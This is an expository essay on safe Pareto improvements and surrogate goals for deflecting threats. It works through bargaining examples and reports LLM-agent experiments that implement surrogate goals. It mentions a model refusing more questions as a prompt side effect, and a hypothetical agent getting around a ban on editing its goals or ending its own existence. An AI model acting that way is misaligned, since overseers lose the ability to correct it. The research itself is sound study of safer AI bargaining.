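In the Demand Game, for instance, Aliceland's parliament could order its commission to send the army to demand the desert whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia's commission is free to respond, its best response is to give way, and Aliceland gets 2, the most it could get under the SPI. But if Bobbesia's parliament has already told its commission to send the army unless Aliceland gives matching instructions, Aliceland's order leads to war.

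### Improving on every strategy

One way to close the gap is to define an SPI without reference to a particular default. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) require an SPI to leave every player at least as well off for every combination of programs the players might submit. The SPI must then also improve on the strategy of giving an order to insist on 5.

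In the patent dispute, the firm can therefore insist on 5 and still go to arbitration if the rival refuses. If the rival gives in with probability 0.7 as before, the firm expects 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, which is better than all three options in the table.

Let *S* be the set of strategies a party could use without the SPI, and let *f*(*s*) be the transformed version of strategy *s*. Let *V*(*x*) be the party's expected utility from using *x*, given its beliefs about the counterpart. Suppose that, **with the counterpart's behaviour held fixed**, *V*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ *V*(*s*) for every *s* in *S*. Then some transformed strategy is optimal among all the original and transformed strategies.

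1. Let *x* be a strategy with the highest expected utility among all the originals and their transformed versions. (There must be one if the number of strategies is finite.)
2. If *x* is a transformed strategy, there is nothing left to prove.
3. If *x* is an original strategy, then *V*(*f*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*). No strategy does better than *x*, so *f*(*x*) must do equally well, and it is a transformed strategy.

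The party may still prefer another option to the transformed version of its default. The firm does best with arbitration and a demand for 5, not with the 2.6 option that the argument for SPIs started from. The rival may then be worse off than if both firms had kept to their defaults, even though arbitration is better for it than a trial against the same demand.

The argument also covers only the strategies in *S* and their transformed versions. If the firm could use a different SPI that gave it more, it would have to compare the two. And since the inequality is weak, the firm might gain nothing from the transformation, and then even a small setup cost would be a reason not to adopt it.

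### The assumption about the counterpart

The phrase in bold causes most of the difficulty. An SPI changes everyone's strategy at once, so the definition compares a party's payoff when all sides adopt the SPI with its payoff when none do. The proof depends on what happens when one party changes its strategy while the other side's stays the same.

An SPI can make every player better off than the default without being any player's best choice. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players would otherwise defect, switching both to cooperation is an SPI with respect to that pair of strategies, since each gets 3 instead of 2. But a player who takes the other's choice as given loses 2 by switching to cooperation, whether the other defects (0 instead of 2) or cooperates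 (3 instead of 5).

Conditional commitments can solve this problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program, which they credit to McAfee, that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program gets 2 against a player who always defects, the same as plain defection would. It gets 3 against a copy of itself, where plain defection would get 2. So if the other player might use only these two programs, a player loses nothing by submitting the conditional program and may gain.

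Other programs could still spoil the result, because a program can read its counterpart's code and react to it. A classically rational party treats the other side's choice of program as fixed, but that program's action may still depend on what the party submits. In the patent dispute, the rival's policy might be to give in to a firm that would go to trial and hold out against one that would accept arbitration. The firm would then lose by offering arbitration, even though the rival's policy stayed the same.

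The table shows how far the rival's probability of giving in, *p*, can fall before arbitration makes the firm worse off. Insisting on 5 with a trial as the fallback has an expected utility of 2.9. With arbitration as the fallback, the expected utility is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 2.9 only if *p* is above 0.475. So the firm still gains from arbitration if the prospect of it lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.5, but loses if *p* falls to 0.4. If the rival refuses to arbitrate but gives in as often as before, the firm's expected utility is still 2.9.

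DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with this by assuming that players are certain the other side won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A renegotiation program plays a default and moves to a Pareto improvement only if both programs accept it. Players are assumed to be certain that, if the two programs don't renegotiate, the counterpart's program will respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to that program's default. This assumption does not follow from the definition of an SPI.

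DiGiovanni therefore separates the justification gap from the question of whether parties prefer an SPI *ex ante*. That question remains open even for an SPI that improves on every original strategy. Extending the SPI to every strategy answers Oesterheld's objection, but the firm still has to predict how its rival will respond.

### Settling the SPI first

Oesterheld's post suggests another solution, which he calls *decision factorization*. The party first decides whether to use the SPI, and then decides how hard to bargain. According to DiGiovanni, Oesterheld thinks an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before it considers any other commitments.

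The firm now first decides whether to have arbitration, knowing that it can still choose afterwards between bargaining by its default and insisting on 5. Before, it had to choose between the SPI version of its default, worth 2.6, and an order to insist on 5, worth 2.9.

| Bargaining instruction | Trial as the fallback | Arbitration as the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain freely | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Insist on 5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

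The firm can get at most 2.9 with a trial as the fallback and 3.8 with arbitration, so it should choose arbitration and then insist on 5. Choosing the fallback first works whenever arbitration is better for the firm however it bargains, which is the condition in the proof above. If the firm's beliefs about its rival are the same throughout, it would reach the same answer by deciding how to bargain first, because insisting on 5 beats bargaining freely and adding arbitration then raises 2.9 to 3.8. The firm would go wrong only if it kept its default way of bargaining without reconsidering it.

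For a single party with settled beliefs, decision factorization helps organize the comparison but gives no new reason to adopt an SPI. The order matters more if the first decision changes who makes the second, or what that person cares about. This is DiGiovanni's reason for adopting a surrogate goal early. An agent that already has the goal can lose something if a threat against that goal is carried out, so it has a reason not to provoke such threats with excessive demands. Someone without the goal who sets the demands beforehand lacks that reason.

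Decision factorization also assumes that the firm can combine arbitration with any way of bargaining, and the rival may not allow this. It might agree to arbitration only if the firm lets its lawyer bargain freely, much as the parliaments in the Demand Game require matching instructions. The bottom right cell of the table is then unavailable, so the firm has to choose between 2.0, 2.6 and 2.9, and it turns down the SPI. The rival has a reason to set this condition, because unconditional arbitration makes it less risky for the firm to insist on 5.

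But the rival could reason the same way as the firm. However hard the firm bargains, the rival would prefer arbitration to court if negotiation fails. If it takes the firm's demand as given, it should agree to arbitration without conditions. If it thinks that agreeing would lead the firm to demand more, it has a reason to refuse. The rival can't learn which of these beliefs is correct by splitting the decision.

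Another problem is that parties rarely make all their bargaining decisions at once. Oesterheld imagines that in 20 years he will instruct an AI to manage his resources. He says it would be a problem if, knowing he would use surrogate goals anyway, he made many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems. He would then have made some of the bargaining decisions that were supposed to come after the surrogate goal before formally adopting it, expecting conflict to harm him less.

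In real life, then, someone has to arrange for the SPI to come first. DiGiovanni can describe the 2024 model as if players chose a transformation before choosing their programs, but he notes that the model has no such stage, since players choose only programs.

### Can a party avoid the question by having no probabilities?

Oesterheld and Conitzer's principals do not assign probabilities, so they could not calculate the 2.9 that makes insisting on 5 look best. One reason for this assumption is that nobody has a good way to predict which equilibrium the players will choose. Oesterheld said in a podcast interview (Filan 2023) that prediction might be even harder for AI systems that meet for the first time on such a problem, because they may lack shared conventions like those that help people coordinate.

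But the firm cannot justify the SPI merely by giving up on prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule for principals without probabilities is to prefer an option that never does worse than another and sometimes does better. This rule gives the firm a reason to choose the SPI over the default, but not over the order to insist on 5. If the rival gives in, insisting gets the firm 5, while the SPI gets it at most 3. If the rival refuses, insisting gets it −2, while the SPI gets it at least 1.

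The same rule sometimes counts against the SPI. If Aliceland knew that Bobbesia's parliament would leave its commission free to respond, ordering the army to be sent would give Aliceland 2 for certain. The SPI would give it 0, 1 or 2, depending on how the commissions play, so Aliceland could prefer the order without estimating any probabilities.

The firm could use a more cautious rule and choose the option with the best worst case. It would then prefer the SPI, whose worst outcome is 1, to the default and to insisting with a trial as the fallback, whose worst outcomes are both −2. But an expected-utility maximizer doesn't follow this rule, and the rule has drawbacks. Suppose the firm could also accept an offer worth 1.5 for certain. Under the cautious rule, it would choose the offer over the SPI, even though with the SPI its lawyer would get a settlement worth 3 most of the time.

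Uncertainty about the rival is not in itself a reason to prefer the SPI either. If the firm can say only that the probability of the rival giving in is between 0.6 and 0.75, its expected utility from insisting is between 2.2 and 3.25. The SPI's 2.6 falls inside this range, so either option could be better. If the probability range were 0.7 to 0.8, insisting would be better at every probability in it.

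I think that refusing to assign probabilities is a defensible reason to prefer an SPI to its default, but that it doesn't settle whether the SPI is better than other strategies.

Oesterheld told Filan that people who build AI systems are less able to leave the question open than people who describe human behaviour, because the builders must eventually decide how the system will choose.

Another argument for doing without probabilities is that the players' beliefs are a poor basis for an agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players may disagree about what would happen by default and that each has a reason to misreport its beliefs to get a better deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for agreements that improve on the original game whatever the players believe.

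One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Conceding is always worse for Player 2 than swerving, so he never does it by default. Under the SPI, the players make their choices in a *token game*, a mock game whose moves take effect only through the players' commitments. They commit to real actions and payments to each other that move every payoff halfway towards 5.

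| Choices (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players treat the two games alike, neither can lose by switching to the token game, but Player 1 may have a better option. Suppose both players expect the symmetric equilibrium, in which each dares with probability 1/6. Each then expects about 2.67 from the original game and 3.83 from the token game. Player 1 could refuse the token game and make a single binding offer, under which Player 2 concedes and she pays him 3. She would end up with 5, which is more than she expects from the token game, and he would end up with 3. He does better to accept, since he expects only 2.67 if he refuses and they play the original game.

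Player 1 should make this offer if she thinks Player 2 is more likely than not to accept it. He might refuse because he expects to win the original game or wants her to believe that he does, and she may find it hard to tell how likely he is to refuse. The players can adopt the token game without agreeing on a forecast, but Player 1 still needs one to choose between proposing it and making her offer.

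## Redirecting threats with a surrogate goal

In a threat, one party promises to harm another unless it gets something the other has. This is more one-sided than the disputes so far, in which both sides wanted the same thing and a clash hurt them both. A *surrogate goal* is an SPI for such conflicts. The party that expects threats makes its delegate also averse to something the party itself does not mind, hoping that threateners will target that instead. If the delegate then refuses a demand and the threatener carries out such a threat, the party loses nothing it cares about.

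### When a threat pays

Suppose a woman owns a hotel that holds the only licence for a beach bar, worth 4 to whoever has it. The owner of a rival hotel threatens to run a smear campaign against her unless she hands over the licence. The campaign would cost her 10 in lost bookings and cost him 2.

Schelling distinguishes threats like this from announcements of what one would have reason to do anyway, such as a firm saying it will match a competitor's price cut. The rival has no reason to run the campaign for its own sake, because if the owner refuses, he would spend 2 and still not have the licence. He gains only if she believes he would do it, so he has to bind himself. He could stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who does not bear the costs.

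Once the rival has bound himself, he gets 4 if the owner concedes and loses 2 if she does not. If she concedes with probability *q*, the threat pays when

4*q* > 2(1 − *q*), which means when *q* is above 1/3.

The damage to the owner does not appear in this inequality. The rival cares about it only because it makes her more likely to concede. He would be just as happy with a threat that did her no harm, provided it made her concede as often and was no worse for him.

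The best time to resist a threat is before anyone makes it. Schelling's advice to a potential target includes doing the forbidden thing first, committing to do it, sharing the risk with others, or being impossible to reach. For example, if a police officer writes a driver's number on an unerasable ticket before speaking to him, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening the officer. But being impossible to reach doesn't help if the threatener has already committed himself. A surrogate goal also has to be in place before the threatener commits, but it is meant to leave the threat as profitable as before and change only what he threatens to do.

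A threat can affect a settlement even if nobody ever carries it out. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cover threats. In his model, each party first chooses a threat, then they bargain, knowing that both threats take effect if they fail to agree. The payoffs they would then receive are the *disagreement point*. Nash's solution is the settlement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

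Suppose the hotel owners bargain over a payment *R* instead of the licence, and only the rival can make a threat. The disagreement point is −10 for the owner and −2 for the rival, so a payment of *R* leaves her 10 − *R* better off than disagreement and him *R* + 2 better off. The product of these gains is largest when *R* = (10 − 2)/2 = 4. The payment rises by half of any extra loss to the owner from disagreement and falls by half of any extra loss to the rival.

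Nash's parties always settle, and his model assumes they would otherwise carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts than in Nash's one-off game. In practice, threats also fail. Schelling points out that neither side can estimate the other's costs exactly, messages may not get through, and both sides may end up committed at once.

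### A platinum sphere

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. The name comes from the first published account, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She therefore acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She now maximizes *U* + *V*, where *U* is her original utility function and *V* represents the aversion. Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her, and if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive. She may still lose money to him, so the surrogate goal removes only the worst result of extortion.

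Baumann chose such an odd object so that the aversion would not interfere with the rest of Alice's life, since platinum spheres of that size do not appear by accident. Alternatively, she could mind the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. She would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which is difficult.

The new goal should also be largely unrelated to the old one. An aversion to murder would be a poor choice for Alice, since Bob could violate both goals by killing her. Even with unrelated goals, he might threaten to kill her *and* make the sphere to put as much pressure on her as possible. Baumann proposes making the aversion grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one.

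If Bob thinks Alice is only pretending to dislike spheres, he will threaten her life, and she will respond as she would have without the surrogate goal. She then gets no benefit from the goal, but she is no worse off than before. It is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it, because once she really dislikes spheres, she has a reason to keep quiet about it.

Baumann also wants the change to be *threatener-neutral*, meaning that it makes threatening Alice neither more nor less attractive. If the change makes threats less attractive, threateners may punish her to discourage such changes, and they would direct the punishment at her original goal, because that is all she cares about when she decides whether to change. If it makes threats more attractive, she will receive more of them. Exact neutrality is difficult because making a platinum sphere is legal, unlike making a death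 threat, and the price of platinum may change.

People can't easily choose what to care about, although Baumann tentatively suggests that anger at flag burning might work like a surrogate goal for a country's success. He thinks the idea is more practical for advanced AI systems, because their builders could include the surrogate goal from the start and opponents might be able to verify it by simulating the system.

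### Conceding to either threat equally often

The delegate only has to respond to threats in the right way; it does not have to dislike anything new. DiGiovanni, drawing on joint work with Mia Taylor, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Julian Stastny and Jesse Clifton, calls a policy *concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, the delegate is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. This difference gives the threatener a reason to prefer the surrogate threat.

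Suppose the hotel owner leaves the matter to a manager with binding instructions. If the rival threatens to burn 1.9 of his own money, the manager must treat this exactly like a threat to run the smear campaign. The manager concedes to either threat with probability 0.7. Burning the money costs the owner nothing.

| The rival's threat | Owner's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
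| Run the smear campaign | 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−10) = −5.8 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) = 2.2 |
| Burn 1.9 of his own money | 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 0 = −2.8 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−1.9) = 2.23 |

The owner gives up the licence as often as before, but she no longer faces a 0.3 chance of losing 10. The rival gains 0.03, so he too prefers threatening to burn money.

A doubt of half a percentage point is enough to eliminate a gain of 0.03. If the rival thinks the manager will concede to the burning threat with a probability below about 0.695, he will go back to threatening the campaign. The owner can make the arrangement more robust by recognizing a cheaper surrogate threat. If the rival has to burn only 1, he will prefer the surrogate threat as long as he thinks it works with a probability above 0.64. DiGiovanni allows for this by letting the ratio of the two costs vary, so that a target can compensate threateners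 for the risk that its stated policy is not its real one.

Conceding less often to threats against the original goal also makes the arrangement sturdier. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions this option and its main drawback, that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. Suppose the manager concedes to the campaign threat with probability 0.65 instead of 0.7. The rival then expects only 1.9 from that threat, so he has a much stronger reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. But if he threatens the campaign anyway, the owner expects −6.1, worse than the −5.8 she would have had without a surrogate goal.

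DiGiovanni calls the surrogate goal an approximate SPI because the threatener might demand very slightly more when the threat is cheaper to carry out. Under Nash's solution, if the manager treats the burning as a loss of 10, the payment rises from (10 − 2)/2 = 4 to (10 − 1.9)/2 = 4.05. The comparison in the table also assumes the owner would have picked the same 0.7 without planning to use a surrogate goal. Kovarik, who thinks the usual framing of SPIs is unrealistic, doubts assumptions of this kind.

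### Threats that nobody would otherwise have made

Now suppose the manager concedes with probability 0.33. The rival expects 0.33 × 4 − 0.67 × 2 = −0.02 from threatening the campaign, so without the surrogate goal he would make no threat. But he expects 0.33 × 4 − 0.67 × 1.9 ≈ 0.05 from threatening to burn money, so he makes that threat. The owner's expected payoff falls from 0 to −1.32.

The surrogate goal is still safe against any fixed strategy the rival might use. The owner loses because the rival changes strategy once the surrogate goal exists, just as South could raise its demand once a lottery had replaced war.

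With costs of 2 and 1.9, the problem arises only if the probability of conceding is between about 0.322 and 0.333. If the rival has to burn only 1, it arises between 0.2 and 0.333. The discount that makes the rival more willing to switch despite his doubts therefore also gives people who would not otherwise have threatened the owner a reason to do so.

To decide whether to adopt the surrogate goal, the owner has to estimate how likely each kind of rival is. Suppose she thinks she might face one of two rivals. The first would threaten her with or without the surrogate goal and expects her to concede with probability 0.7. The second would threaten her only if she has the surrogate goal and expects her to concede with probability 0.33. If both are right about the manager's policy towards them, the surrogate goal gains her 3 against the first and loses her 1.32 against the second. It is therefore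 worth adopting unless the second is more than about 2.3 times as likely as the first.

For the rival, the advantage of threatening to burn banknotes in his garden rather than run a smear campaign may be much larger than the owner intended. A smear campaign might lead to a lawsuit or damage his own reputation, and these risks may be what has kept him from threatening one. Burning banknotes carries few such risks. If the owner counts only what he would spend on advertisements, she will think the two threats cost about the same and may attract many new threats.

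### Binding the manager and convincing the rival

The owner will also be tempted to drop the policy. When the rival threatens to burn his money, she loses 4 by conceding and nothing by refusing, so she would like to tell the manager to refuse. If the rival expects this, he will lose 1.9 and gain nothing by threatening to burn money, so he will threaten the campaign instead, and she will be back at −5.8.

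The owner therefore needs a commitment that still holds after the threat arrives. In the Demand Game, Aliceland's commission had to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were a war, even though the clash did the country no harm. The owner similarly has to bind the manager to treat the burning of money as if it were harmful. A manager who hated seeing money burned would not need this instruction, since refusing the demand would make him worse off. But the owner might still dismiss him and take over the negotiation herself.

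An agent that changes its own goals has a version of the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, objected that the modified agent would not want to keep its new goals. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect that new goal with another surrogate goal, or to remove the aversion so that nobody can exploit it. Baumann suggests that she could also come to care about keeping her modified values. He admits it is unclear how to build such a commitment, since a flat ban on changing her goals might prevent changes she would have other reasons to make.

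In the comments on Baumann's post, one reader suggested addressing this problem by choosing an event that happens naturally now and then and is easy to prevent. If people would only ever make spheres to extort money from Alice, the simplest way for her to prevent them is to stop minding them. If the event also occurs naturally, she has a reason to keep her aversion, because without it she would no longer prevent the natural cases. The same reader doubted that a rule against editing the aversion would be enough, since the agent might get around it, for example by changing how it makes decisions or even ending its own existence. Baumann replied that Alice might keep the aversion because threateners could punish her for removing it.

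Even if the commitment is sound, the rival has to believe in it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann points out that people usually infer what others care about from what they do. The owner visibly works hard to keep her bookings, but she spends no money on preventing strangers from burning theirs and doesn't want the manager to either. This keeps the surrogate goal from interfering with her other goals, but it also makes the surrogate goal look fake. She could spend a little on it for show, which would be a cost of the arrangement, or find a way to let the rival inspect the manager's instructions directly.

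Threateners often rely on what people in general dislike instead of studying the particular target. A man in a fistfight expects a punch in the face to work because most people dislike being punched, and he will not believe an opponent who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more. Baumann thinks this may partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals. A whole population would have to adopt one together. A punch might also knock the opponent out so that he cannot fight back, which a tap on the chest would not do. To make up for this, the opponent would have to convincingly act unconscious.

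A threat may also affect people besides its target. If Alice's relatives want her to live, Bob may prefer threatening her life to threatening to make her sphere, because a threat to her life also puts pressure on them. The relatives could adopt an aversion to the same sphere, but they would then be exposed to threats meant for her alone. Ideally, Baumann says, everyone would pick surrogate goals that overlap exactly as much as their original goals do. He sees no obvious way to coordinate on this, and some people might do better with a different surrogate goal from the one the scheme assigns them.

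### When only the threatener knows the costs

To make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the rival than the campaign, the owner must know what each would cost the rival. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), only the threatener knows these costs.

Baumann starts with a game without a surrogate goal. The target either pays *R* or refuses, and if she refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. If he does, she loses *T* and he gets θ, which only he knows. If everyone knew that θ was negative, he would never carry out the threat and she would never pay. But θ might be positive, for instance because a reputation for ruthlessness is worth more to him than the campaign costs, so the threat can be credible even though he has not committed to carrying it out. The target pays if *R* is less than *T* times the probability that θ is at least zero. With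 *R* = 4 and *T* = 10, she pays if that probability is above 0.4.

With a surrogate goal, the threatener gets θ_O from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. Baumann assumes that the surrogate goal is perfectly credible, so the threatener aims at it whenever θ_S is greater than θ_O. If *p* is the probability that he carries out the threat, the target's expected gain from the surrogate goal is

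*p* · *T* · P(θ_S > θ_O).

The target also loses something, because a threatener who finds the surrogate threat cheaper is in a stronger bargaining position. Baumann estimates this loss from Nash's solution. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. If carrying it out would cost the threatener *C*, the target pays α(*T* − *C*)/2, so each unit that he saves by switching raises her payment by α/2. Her expected loss is therefore

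α · E[(θ_S − θ_O)⁺] / 2,

where E stands for the average and the plus sign means that cases in which θ_S is below θ_O count as zero.

In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average of θ_O is 0 and the average of θ_S is μ, so a higher μ makes the surrogate goal friendlier to threateners. The table shows the rounded results of his formulas for a target like the hotel owner, with *T* = 10, *p* = 0.3 and α = 1.

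| μ | Probability that the threatener chooses the surrogate threat | Gain | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.76 | 1.03 | 1.74 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 2.99 | 2.00 | 0.99 |

If the surrogate threat costs the threatener the same on average as the original (μ = 0), it redirects only half of the threats. The target does best with a μ of about 1.5, which makes the surrogate threat much more attractive than the original. When both sides know the costs, a tiny discount redirects every threat. A target who does not know them has to offer a discount large enough that the threatener would prefer the surrogate threat under most of the costs the threatener might face.

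Baumann concludes that the target cannot keep the bargaining loss very small and still have a high chance of redirecting the threat. He adds that, for some values of *T*, *p* and α, no surrogate goal may be worth adopting, though the gain could outweigh the loss if *T* is large. In the normal example, some surrogate goal always gives a net gain under his formulas, because a very unfriendly one attracts only a few threats, from people who save almost nothing by switching. But if *p* · *T* is 0.3 instead of 3, the gain never reaches 0.001, so almost any other drawback of adopting the surrogate goal would outweigh it.

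The two formulas are not fully consistent, because Nash's solution assumes that the parties always settle, while the gain comes entirely from cases in which they don't. Baumann says that the right disagreement point is debatable and that he is mainly interested in the general shape of the trade-off. His formulas also keep *p* fixed and assume that somebody threatens the target regardless of the surrogate goal. A surrogate goal more favorable to threateners would attract extra threats, so the best μ is probably lower than in the table.

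### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to build the hotel manager's policy into agents based on language models. If someone threatened to burn his own money, the agents were meant to respond as they would if he threatened to spend the same amount on hurting the user. The researchers say they know of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or SPIs.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory, and the agent must give in or refuse. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money it would have spent spreading them. The researchers first had to steer the models' ordinary behaviour, because some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made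 the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, so that it learns to answer surrogate threats as it used to answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step method asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation.
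- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The three-step method uses separate conversations to deal with a problem much like the hotel owner's. A model that recognizes a surrogate threat may refuse to give in because the user won't be harmed. With separate conversations, the model that decides how to respond never sees the surrogate threat, so if the rewriting is accurate, it responds as it would to the ordinary threat.

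The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often the model gave in. Their main measure was the squared difference between the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before the change and the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after it, averaged over the scenarios. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order was the same for all the models they compared, although the older GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

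Another 1,216 scenarios tested whether the agents would start to protect money from fire when nobody made a threat. The researchers converted the squared differences into approximate changes in the probability that an agent would act to save the money.

| Method | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | 1 to 5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
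| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10 points |

The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

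These models are several generations old (the fine-tuning dates from April 2024), so the poor results for the simple prompt may not hold for current ones. The scenarios are also simpler than many real disputes. For example, if the restaurant owner could answer the rumours with his own advertising campaign, it would be unclear what the matching response to burning money should be.

The experiments test whether the behaviour can be produced, not whether adopting it is rational. The researchers wrote all the threats themselves, so no threatener chose between burning money and hurting the user, and they made the two threats equally costly, which would leave a threatener indifferent between them. But the accuracy they measured does affect whether a surrogate goal is worth adopting. They note that an average squared difference of 0.001 would correspond to an error of about 3 percentage points.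 Suppose the hotel manager conceded to the surrogate threat with probability 0.67 instead of 0.7, and the rival knew it. The rival would then switch from threatening the campaign to threatening to burn money only if he had to burn less than about 1.45. When the manager treated both threats alike, he was willing to burn 1.9. Threatening to burn 1.45 is profitable whenever the probability of conceding is above about 0.27, so a less accurate manager leaves the owner open to more threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

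## Renegotiation programs and the incentive to use them

A surrogate goal can fail because the threatener does not believe in it, or because he behaves differently once it exists. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid the first problem by assuming that each party can read the other's instructions exactly. They then ask what a party must believe about the other side's reaction for an SPI to be in its own interest. Their SPI is a program that bargains as its owner otherwise would and, if bargaining fails, looks for an outcome that is better for both sides.

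### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program without knowing which one the other is submitting. The programs then read each other's code and pick the actions in the base game. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1's action is *p*₁(*p*₂), player 2's action is *p*₂(*p*₁), and player *i*'s payoff is

*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)).

A program can be a law as well as software. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that countries might write climate bills whose force depends on the terms of other countries' bills. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that every program finishes running against every other. This rules out, for example, two programs that run forever because each simulates the other.

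McAfee's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, dates from 1984. Macé and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the work by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. They compare it, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a program that always cooperates and one that always defects:

| Player 1's program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
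|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two CliqueBots form a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to DefectBot would get 1 instead of 2. But two DefectBots also form one, since a player who switches to CliqueBot alone still gets 1. CliqueBot is also fragile, because if two players write the same idea in slightly different code, their programs won't match and both will defect.

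DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who fail to reach an equilibrium, whereas Tennenholtz and most later writers on program games ask which outcomes can be equilibria.

### How two players can both demand too much

For this they use subjective equilibrium, a concept they take from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Let βᵢ be player *i*'s belief, a probability distribution over the programs that player *j* might submit. A pair of programs (*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) with beliefs (β₁, β₂) is a subjective equilibrium if, for each player *i* and every program *p*ᵢ that *i* could submit,

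E[*U*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ\*, *p*ⱼ)] ≥ E[*U*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)],

where E is the average over programs *p*ⱼ drawn from βᵢ. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each program has to be a best reply to the program that the other player actually submits. Assuming a Nash equilibrium would therefore rule out from the start the case in which each player plays her part in a different equilibrium, which is the case that an SPI is for.

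Almost any behaviour belongs to some subjective equilibrium, given strange enough beliefs, so showing that renegotiation appears in one would mean little. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for *any* beliefs satisfying a certain assumption, a player does at least as well by renegotiating.

One example is the Scheduling Game. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, and they meet only if both assistants pick the same slot.

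| What the assistants pick | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 has probably submitted a program that picks Slot 1 if her code is "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. This would be a sensible program for him to write, because it gets him his favourite slot if the other player will accept it and avoids a clash if she won't. But her best reply to it is "always Slot 1", which gives her a payoff of 3.

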